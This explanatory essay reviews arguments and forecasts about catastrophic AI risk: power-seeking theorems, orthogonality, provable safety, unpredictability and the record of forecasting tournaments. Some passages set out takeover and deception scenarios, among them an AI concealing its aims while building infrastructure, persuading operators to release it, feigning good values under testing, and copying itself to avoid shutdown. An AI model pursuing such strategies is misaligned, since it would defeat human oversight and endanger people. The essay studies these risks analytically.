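Everyone knows Stockfish's goal, but the two sides disagree about what goals an AI would have, and we can't infer them from a system's skill. If Yudkowsky's friend were an excellent driver who secretly wanted to visit the seaside, he would use his skill to take them there.

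Chess also guarantees that one side's win is the other side's loss. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney points out that one agent can sometimes have power without another losing it. He imagines friends ordering pizza, all so polite that they would go along with anyone's suggestion, so each of them has complete power over the toppings. When agents want different things and won't defer to each other, Tarsney thinks power becomes at least partly a contest. So predicting that an AI system will reach its goals means predicting a human defeat only if those goals conflict with ours.

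Chess players start with equal forces. A decent club player who began with an extra queen and two extra rooks would usually beat Stockfish without understanding its moves any better. A newly built AI system would start with no factories, army or legal rights, while people would have all three. How much intelligence can make up for this depends on the physical world, so we can't infer it from chess. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such a system would hide its intentions and hire people for small, innocent-looking tasks until it had its own infrastructure. That strategy is plausible, but the system would have to avoid detection the whole time.

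Finally, Stockfish pursues one goal in every position, but an AI system might not pursue any goal so consistently. Bales and colleagues describe a disagreement about this between Joe Carlsmith and the engineer Eric Drexler. Carlsmith expects developers to build systems with goals because such systems are better at complicated tasks, and he thinks training for those tasks could also produce goals unintentionally. Drexler thinks people can and should build advanced AI without goals of this kind. Some writers argue that any highly optimised system will behave as if it were maximising a single measure of value, because otherwise others could exploit its inconsistencies. Tarsney assumes such behaviour in his mathematics but is sceptical of this argument for it.

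This objection has become somewhat weaker as companies have turned language models into agents. An agent that works on a piece of software for a day has to pursue the same goal throughout. But it can do that without having any goal that lasts beyond the task, and the forecast of catastrophe depends on goals that extend well into the future.

### From useful to pursued

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful for many goals. But he rejects Bostrom's inference from the claim that something would help an agent to the claim that the agent will probably pursue it. Thorstad replies that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe needs an even stronger claim, that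 many intelligent agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

Thorstad is right that these are different claims. In his example, they differ because he cares about other people and so leaves the bank alone. The worry about AI is that developers may fail to produce a system that cares about them. Tarsney adds that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it. Thorstad's comparison with people therefore works only if there is some reason to expect AI systems to have scruples, and training may provide that reason.

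Some researchers have tried to prove that agents will tend to seek power. Thorstad concentrates on a set of theorems published in 2021 by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simplified example, an agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a building and settle in one of three rooms. Each of the four final states has a different value for the agent, but we don't know which value goes with which state. Being switched off is best in only a quarter of the possible ways to assign the values. In the other three-quarters, the agent does better by staying on, because that leaves it more options.

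Thorstad raises a more mathematical form of the partition problem. He objects that engineers could reverse the result by changing the agent's possible states. Suppose they replace the single "off" state with nine harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. In one the agent counts sheep, in another it counts goats, and so on. It can move among these states but can never leave Dreamland. Nine of the twelve final states are now harmless, so by the same counting the agent prefers Dreamland three times in four. A sensible agent would presumably see that the nine states are much the same and value them alike. But then we can infer little about what it will do from the number of states, and the original result loses most of its force as a prediction.

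Tarsney's paper partly defends instrumental convergence. He treats power as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, and proves that an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose greater power in several precise senses. But he also proves that we cannot rank many options by power unless we know something about the agent's goals.

His proof uses an example with four possible outcomes. An agent can either rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise the chance of one outcome to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the rest. An easily pleased agent dislikes only one of the four outcomes, while a hard-to-please agent likes only one. The table shows each agent's chance of getting an outcome it likes.

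| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome to a half |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased | 100% | 83% |
| Hard to please | 33% | 50% |

The two agents choose differently, and we can't predict both choices by asking which option gives more power. Where real options are like this, we can't use instrumental convergence to predict what an agent will choose.

But it predicts much more when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Whatever its goals, an agent that could bring about any outcome it liked would do at least as well as it would in any other situation. Tarsney therefore thinks the forecast depends on the kind of world the system is in. If AI systems exist among many others of similar strength, as people do now, a bid for power is risky, and an agent that makes one may lose things it values. The incentive to seek power is much stronger if one system is far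 ahead of everyone else.

Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the hope that several superintelligences would keep each other in check. They argue that the existing ones could agree to divide the available resources among themselves and would then share an interest in keeping out newcomers, which If Anyone Builds It treats as the same reasoning applied to a coalition. The reply is serious because a balance between AI systems need not include people. But it assumes that the systems could reach such an agreement and trust each other to keep it, which people in similar positions have often found difficult.

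Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, thinks that random goals would bias agents towards some choices without guaranteeing any. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to deal with. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper that builds on instrumental convergence, concedes to Gallow that the thesis gives "an incentive, not a prediction". That seems about right for an agent whose goals and circumstances are unknown, but an incentive can still justify precautions. Banks lock their vaults although most of their customers would never steal, and Tarsney says that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligence would be more than enough to worry about.

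### What goals would training produce?

The criticisms so far do not affect the second argument's first premise. If a superintelligence could have any of an enormous variety of goals, and people have no way to choose among them, we would be remarkably lucky if it wanted what we want. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant system might care only about calculating the digits of pi.

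The thesis is about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns against confusing it with the much stronger claim that a highly intelligent system is about equally likely to have any set of goals. Bales and colleagues report a similar point from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that human intentions, training materials and technical limits will all constrain real systems' goals. Tarsney says explicitly that he has given no reason to think real goals will be anything like random.

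Thorstad goes further and argues that current systems already understand people too well to make the crude mistakes in the standard examples. In one such example, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He grants that training sometimes goes wrong in small ways. For example, one simple system, rewarded for reducing the number of tomatoes that looked dry, learned to put a bucket over its head. But he says no known example comes close to the degree of error a catastrophe would require.

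Thorstad's test shows that the model can predict what people would think of infecting everyone with cancer. It doesn't show what the model would do if it had the power to act, because a system with hostile goals would also be able to give the right answer, and would have reason to. Bostrom made this point in 2012 about a system that cooperates only while cooperation serves its ends. So the test is strong evidence against the fear that a superintelligence would misunderstand its instructions, but much weaker evidence against the fear that it would understand them and pursue something else.

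Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think that a generally intelligent system would reflect on its goals and revise them to make them rationally and ethically coherent. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have threatened large numbers of others without examining their own goals in this way.

### How certain Yudkowsky and Soares can be

Many critics of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accept that its scenario could happen but object to the certainty of its prediction. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, her review for the magazine Asterisk, criticizes the book for "examples that don’t quite make sense and premises that aren’t fully explained". A critic in the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED* says the book has to show that current alignment methods will necessarily fail, not just that they might. That reading fits the title, which states the outcome without qualification.

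A defender of the book in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that it is hard to be more than 90% confident in all the claims needed for safety, so a race to superintelligence carries at least a 10% chance of ruin. His opponent answers that a 10% chance of ruin is not what the book argues for. Both are right. This more cautious argument is much easier to defend than the book's conclusion, and it is enough to make alignment work worthwhile if the work helps.

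Another objection, made in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (2026), is that Yudkowsky and Soares build their conclusion into their definition of "intelligence". The objection has some merit. If an intelligent system is by definition one that steers the world where it wants, then a sufficiently intelligent system will get what it wants, and the Stockfish example adds nothing. The claim is informative only if there are separate reasons to think that the systems companies actually build will have this ability outside their training tasks. Recent progress on long tasks is some evidence that they will, but it is weaker evidence that they would prevail against a whole society trying to stop them.

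### Can anyone prove that an AI system is safe?

A very different group of writers thinks that unpredictability makes alignment impossible. Their most rigorous argument comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can tell correctly, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or will run for ever. This is the *halting problem*, and the proof is short:

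1. Suppose somebody had written a perfect checker that could always tell.
2. We could then write a contrary program. It takes the text of any program, asks the checker whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. If the answer is "it stops", the contrary program runs for ever, and if the answer is "it runs for ever", the contrary program stops.
3. Now we give the contrary program its own text. Whatever the checker answers, the contrary program does the opposite, so the checker is wrong.

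Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this result to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021). As Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain in an essay on predicting AI, the argument is about a system that runs another program and starts hurting people if that program stops. To determine whether the system is safe, a checker would have to determine whether the other program stops. No checker can do that for every program, so none can correctly judge the safety of every AI system.

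The argument applies to any behaviour, not just harm, and Kuhn gives a shorter version in this general form in *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*. The general result is Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. No method can decide correctly for every program whether it has a given property, provided that the property concerns what programs do rather than how they are written, and that some programs have it and others lack it.

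But engineers don't need a method that works for every program. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that nobody can write a general test for whether a program will behave like a calculator, yet people build reliable calculators. Rice's theorem rules out a perfect test for all possible programs, but it doesn't rule out writing a particular program so that someone can prove what it will do. A checker may also answer "I can't tell", and engineers can refuse to use anything that doesn't clearly pass. They would reject some safe programs that way, which is wasteful but not dangerous.

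Some programmers already work like this. They write a proof that their program has a certain property, and separate software checks every step of the proof. Such a proof can establish, for example, that the program will never write to memory outside the part set aside for it, whatever input it receives. The programmers don't have to predict what the program will do with each input, because the proof concerns only that one property.

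Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that an advanced AI system differs from a calculator because it could probably run any program, as language models with enough external memory already can. They think this puts the burden of proof on anyone who says such a system is safe. Developers should carry that burden, but the ability to run any program does not by itself make proof impossible. Engineers spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. People can run any program on top of it, including programs whose behaviour nobody can predict, and the proofs still guarantee limits on which parts of the computer's memory those programs can change.

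Such proofs are hard to extend to AI for two main reasons. First, nobody has an exact definition of harming people or of doing what a user intends, as they do for a memory error. Second, a language model consists of billions of numbers adjusted in training, with no design documents to explain what each one is for. For now, proofs are likely to be more useful for the ordinary software around an AI system, such as the programs that control which files it can open.

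Vinge doubted that such barriers would hold. He asked readers to imagine being locked up by guards who think a million times more slowly than they do. He thought anyone in that position would find a way out, given years of their own time. A proof about memory would not stop a system from persuading its operator to let it out. Vinge also expected that rules strict enough to work would make a system less capable, so competition would favour the dangerous versions. These objections are stronger than the one from Rice's theorem because they apply to the particular systems that people are likely to build.

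### Does prediction get harder as AI gets smarter?

A calculator is easy to predict partly because it is so limited. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that nobody can accurately predict all the actions of an agent smarter than themselves. His proof, which resembles Vinge's Principle, is that anyone who could predict the system's every decision could make the same decisions, so the system would not be smarter than that person.

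*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* extends this argument to gradual progress. More intelligent systems model their surroundings more accurately and use those models to choose their actions. To predict the actions, a person would have to reproduce the model, which gets harder as the model improves and becomes impossible once it is much better than the person's own.

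That is a good argument about complete predictions, but it does not apply to every partial one. A beginner is far worse at chess than Stockfish, but she can predict that it will win and that it will never move a bishop along a row. She infers the first from its goal and the second from the rules of chess. Alignment work needs predictions like these because it aims to know that a system's actions will fall within acceptable limits. Most users would not want a system whose every action they could predict.

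Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that we have to find out what a system's goals are before we can use them to predict anything. They imagine a robot that has learned to find a red square in a maze. Its trainers may believe it has learned to solve mazes. Once released, it finds some red paint and starts painting the ground, because it had actually learned to like red floors. To discover this beforehand, the trainers would have had to predict its behaviour in a new situation, which was the original problem.

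Aiming at goals does not remove the need for prediction, but it changes what people have to predict. The robot's trainers did not need to predict its route through every maze, only whether it would keep looking for squares when it had other ways to find red. They could have tested this by leaving a pot of red paint in the maze. Such a test would be less reliable with a system clever enough to recognise it, and we would need experiments to find out how much less.

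The same essay makes a more ambitious argument, that no simple method could predict whether an intelligent system will do harm. A sufficiently intelligent system could apply such a method to itself and learn the result in advance, but the essay holds that no intelligent system can know for certain how its deliberation will turn out before it deliberates. This reasoning would also rule out predictions that people make reliably. A woman choosing between two jobs may not know which she will take, but she can be practically certain that she won't decide to poison her rivals. A safety test likewise only has to predict a limit on a system's decisions, not the decisions themselves. It doesn't have to be certain, either, since engineers accept small risks in bridges and aircraft.

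If a superintelligence's effects were unpredictable in every respect, nobody could predict that it would wipe out humanity. If people can predict its effects from its goals, as in the chess example, then a system with good goals would have predictably good effects. A pessimist can consistently hold that people can predict where a superintelligence with bad goals would end up, but cannot tell good goals from bad ones before it is too late. That position depends on how well people can detect goals, which no theorem about computation settles.

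*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment* makes a better argument, which is that people have to know an AI system's goal more accurately as its abilities grow. Training gives a system a goal that only approximates what people want, and the approximation does less damage while the system is weak. A hospital manager rewarded for short waiting lists will at first hire more nurses, but a more ingenious one will realize he can shorten the list by making it harder to join. Similarly, a more capable AI system is more likely to find the actions that score well on its own goal and badly on ours.

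Several AI companies plan to deal with this by using each generation of AI to help align the next. The paper's objection is that nobody knows whether AI's ability to help will grow faster than the difficulty of the problem.

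## How accurate forecasts of AI progress and AI risk have been

How fast AI improves partly determines whether it can help align its successors in time. People have been forecasting AI progress for years, and many of their forecasts can now be checked. Others have forecast the chance that AI destroys humanity, usually by 2100, but those forecasts are much harder to check.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

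Much of the evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 80 of them were experts on one or another of these dangers, and the other 89 were *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. Most superforecasters earn the title by finishing a year in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting contest sponsored by the American intelligence services.

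The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%.

The organisers encouraged participants to share their best arguments, but four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this would be puzzling if people weighed evidence like ideal reasoners, but less so if people look for confirmation of what they already believe, especially when nobody will soon prove them wrong. As evidence, the researchers note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others would be. The first pattern may not be a bias, though, because anyone who thinks AI will be fairly harmless until it is far more capable would forecast the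 same way.

### The forecasts that have come due

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
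| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' probabilities as on the superforecasters'. But language models improved at all four tasks for much the same reasons, so the results are closer to one surprise than four. On the olympiad result alone, the ratio is a little under four to one, which is modest evidence in the experts' favour about the speed of AI progress.

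The experts' advantage over the superforecasters on AI looks even more modest beside the forecasts about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. For the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air that year, the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million tonnes and the median expert 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate. The AI experts may have known something the superforecasters didn't, or specialists may tend to expect more progress in their own field.

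The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did no better than the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. These rules suited the questions, many of which concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still did not beat extending the trend.

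Other records also mostly show that people underestimated AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes an experiment in which Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both greatly underestimated scores on tests such as MATH. By the second year, the AI experts had corrected their forecasts somewhat, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

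Forecasts of AI's 2025 benchmark scores were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found the median forecast about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two others. The exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Judging by the reasons they gave, many forecasters seem not to have extended the existing trend and to have expected companies to be reluctant to report high scores.

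These forecasters had to predict only about a year ahead, which helps because errors in estimating growth rates compound. If an ability doubles every seven months but a forecaster expects it to double every twelve, the true figure after one year will be 1.6 times the forecast, a gap the forecaster might attribute to chance. After three years, it will be more than four times the forecast.

### Why accuracy has not shown whom to believe about risk

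Whether the superforecasters or the experts are right about extinction by 2100 can't be checked yet, so the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether accuracy about 2025 could help decide whose long-term forecasts to trust. It sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of the long-term risks. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

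This matters more to the case for alignment work than any of the benchmark results. The best short-term forecasters were divided over how worried to be about AI. If nearly all of them had agreed, outsiders would have had a reason to follow them. As it is, anyone defending an estimate of 0.38% or 3% has to rely on arguments rather than on the track record of the people who hold it.

The finding does not prove that skill at short-term forecasts is useless for long-term ones. Thirty-eight questions, only some of them about AI, are few for ranking people, so the study could have missed a weak link. But there is also reason to expect the link to be weak. Forecasting a benchmark score largely means deciding how far to trust a trend, and there is no trend in the behaviour of superintelligences because none exist yet.

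*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends more tournaments on questions that come due within six to 24 months, so that people can give more weight to forecasters who do well. That seems sensible for questions about capabilities, but the 2022 tournament gives little reason so far to think that such weighting would help with questions about catastrophe. Its next batch of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do with their minds. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

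### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

Some readers of the tournament's results, including Scott Alexander, suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up in April and May 2023 that gave people much more time. It was an *adversarial collaboration*, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

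The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. They found the concerned participants, all experts, through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

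Neither group changed its views much. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with the concerned group's change, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to the attention policymakers and the public paid to AI after GPT-4's release.

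These figures aren't directly comparable to Carlsmith's 5%. In this study, a catastrophe meant only extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people live comfortably under permanent AI control would not count, though Carlsmith would very probably count it as a catastrophe.

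The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. A reasonable person should not expect a crux to raise or lower her estimate on average, because her present estimate should already equal the average of her possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a sceptic might put the risk at 1% and see a 20% chance that testers will find some alarming ability in AI models. If they find it, she will raise her estimate to 3.4%, and if they don't, she will lower it to 0.4%. The weighted average of these two estimates is 1%.

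One of the best cruxes was much like this. It asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of the disagreement would therefore remain in 2030, whatever the answer. Other questions mattered mainly to one side. The concerned group wanted to know how alignment research would go, and the sceptics wanted to know whether lethal technologies would emerge or AI models would actually seek power.

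The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave 88%. The two groups were also fairly close on the chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. They differed over how soon AI would far surpass people. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, the median concerned participant answered 2045 and the median sceptic 2450.

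Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of this to general outlook. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. A benchmark score could not confirm or refute either starting point, and the same is true of Alexander's two reference classes.

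### A prize problem solved early

Since mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Its 339 experts include leading computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

In August and September 2025, the panel forecast when AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each, and mathematicians had solved only one. According to the panel's own page, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of doing so by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

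On 8 September 2026, less than a year after the survey closed, OpenAI announced its solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. The result is that the fluid equations can sometimes "blow up", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). About 10,000 AI agents explored many approaches in parallel, and the proof checker Lean then verified the result (Schneider, *Headlines and inside stories*, 2026). The work took 88 hours, and the mathematicians who coordinated the agents did not contribute expertise on the subject, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026).

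Events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so a single miss of this kind proves little. This one counts for more because it follows the misses on the olympiad and the benchmarks, and because of the reasons people gave. Many who forecast low thought the problems needed a creativity that language models lacked, or pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. One cited the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about them. Those who forecast high often relied on a January 2025 remark by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one, within "a year or year and a half". One was solved within two months of the time he gave, but not by Google DeepMind.

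The forecast for 2027 could still officially prove correct. The answer to the question will be no unless there are credible reports from the Clay institute that AI, or people with substantial help from AI, have found a solution. Many forecasters who gave low probabilities had noticed that the institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and they thought this made 2027 almost impossible. The question requires only a report, not an award, so they may have given the delay too much weight. Their 10% was partly a forecast about the institute's procedures, and it understates what some of them thought AI could do. Daily Baltic reported that the prizes remained unclaimed as of early December 2026, and OpenAI had said it would not seek one.

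In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would reach 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The set had only 15 problems, and the model solved five, so the advance was smaller than the dates suggest. The forecast was still poor, because the median expert expected this to take five years and it took weeks.

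### When forecasters now expect AGI

Forecasters have noticed these errors and adjusted. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 264 panellists estimated how much AI would have affected society by 2040, first in summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026. They used a scale on which electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, which is reasonable if they had been more mistaken.

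The same survey asked about AGI, defined as a commercial AI system that can outdo a very good professional at nearly all the mental work in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. Both groups gave only an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100, so the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) of AGI by 2050. Strictly, the question was also about when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, which may be some time after it arrives.

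The panel again seemed to underestimate AI progress on a shorter-term question. It had to predict the longest time horizon that any AI model would reach by the end of 2026, based on software tasks completed 80% of the time instead of half. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model that had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

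Some forecasters have overestimated the pace of AI progress. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, reviewed its predictions in 2026 and judged that AI was progressing at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Even so, it moved its forecasts slightly earlier that summer. It focuses on what it calls an automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

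The group's simplest method extends a trend in how much AI speeds programmers up. One member's middle guesses were that:

1. AI already makes the programmers at leading companies twice as fast, which means that it adds once their normal speed.
2. The added speed doubles every five months.
3. An automated coder would make them 20 times as fast, which means adding 19 times their normal speed.

Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which runs from mid-2026 to spring 2028. But the answer depends heavily on guesses that nobody can check well. METR once measured a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2, though it thought this was too low because keen users of AI were less likely to take part. The same calculation gives 33 months if the starting speed-up is 1.2, and three and a half years if it is 2 but the doubling time is ten months. The group's members allow for such errors. One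 lowered the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from the full model's 70% to 60%. All these forecasts also assume that only technical limits hold AI back, so they would not be wrong if a government slowed the technology down.

An automated coder is narrower than the panel's AGI, so the gap between 2028 and 2050 exaggerates the disagreement. Part of the remaining disagreement is about how quickly AI's abilities lead to changes in the world. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a forecaster compares self-driving cars to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because companies have to expand city by city and deal with one set of regulations after another. The AI Futures Project's record supports him. Its forecasts of the technology's speed were fairly close, but its worst error was about how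 much public attention AI would get, and it had expected the Chinese government to take charge of the country's AI companies by mid-2026.

Superforecasters and most experts have repeatedly expected AI to reach particular benchmark scores and milestones later than it did, though a few enthusiasts have made the opposite mistake. People who plan alignment work around a typical forecast from 2022 or 2025 have probably allowed themselves too much time.

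### What the record can show about catastrophe

In May and June 2026, the panel forecast the risks of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability of a catastrophe in which AI leads to the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts gave separate answers for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one where it matches or surpasses the best people by then.

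| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures can't be combined into a single estimate by using the panel's forecast for rapid progress, because that forecast isn't the probability that rapid progress will happen. The question asked what share of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. Murphy and colleagues at first reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance, but someone who is certain that 23% of panellists will choose "rapid" has not given it a 23% chance. Critics pointed this out in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute changed its wording.

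According to the table, errors about timing have some bearing on risk. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. Someone who accepts the experts' figures and then learns that AI is advancing faster than she thought should move her estimate from the left-hand column towards the right. But the forecasting record is evidence only about speed. Nobody has tested whether 10% is the right figure for rapid progress, and some critics doubt that such numbers should guide policy at all.

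The next few years will not test the forecasts of catastrophe either. Suppose the concerned group's 20% risk of catastrophe by 2100 were spread evenly over the years from 2023. The chance of getting through 2030 safely would then be about 98%. With the sceptics' 0.12% risk, it would be about 99.99%. Both groups expect no catastrophe by 2030, so getting there safely would be almost no evidence for the sceptics' forecast. It would be even weaker evidence if, as the concerned group believes, the danger comes mostly after AI has overtaken people.

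Forecasts of how society will respond may be easier to check. Some panellists expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity, a version of Carlsmith's hope for warning shots. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models, but it suggests that governments may also act sooner than forecasters expect.

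The panel also considered an event caused by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031, so people could learn something about these estimates fairly soon. They would learn less about misalignment, because the panellists thought the event would most likely come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and such errors can occur without the AI having goals of its own.

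## Whether probabilities of AI catastrophe should guide policy

The experts' 10% for rapid progress is an untested judgement, and so is a similar figure that made headlines in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Maxwell (2026) noted in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that Hubinger thought current risks were low. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objected that the number sounds scientific but is not based on data.

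Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, had already made this objection at length in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They object to governments acting on forecasts of extinction. They don't mind researchers making such forecasts as an academic exercise, and they think companies may find them useful.

### Where a probability could come from

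Most estimates of risk come from past cases. A car insurer counts accidents among similar drivers. The resulting estimate may shift by a fifth or so depending on which drivers count as similar, but the insurer can tolerate that. Political events are harder to classify, though Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, has argued that even a Greek exit from the euro could be grouped with failed negotiations or forced currency changes. For extinction by AI, Narayanan and Kapoor find no reference class that is close enough. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but we can't infer from these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Alexander's comparison of rival reference classes, which gave 0% and 100%, supports their conclusion.

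A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can work out how much rarer the large ones are. With physics and data from nuclear tests, they can estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin farming. No comparable theory covers technological progress and government. Some forecasters estimate the computing power AGI would need by assuming that it must do about as many calculations as a human brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people would stay in control.

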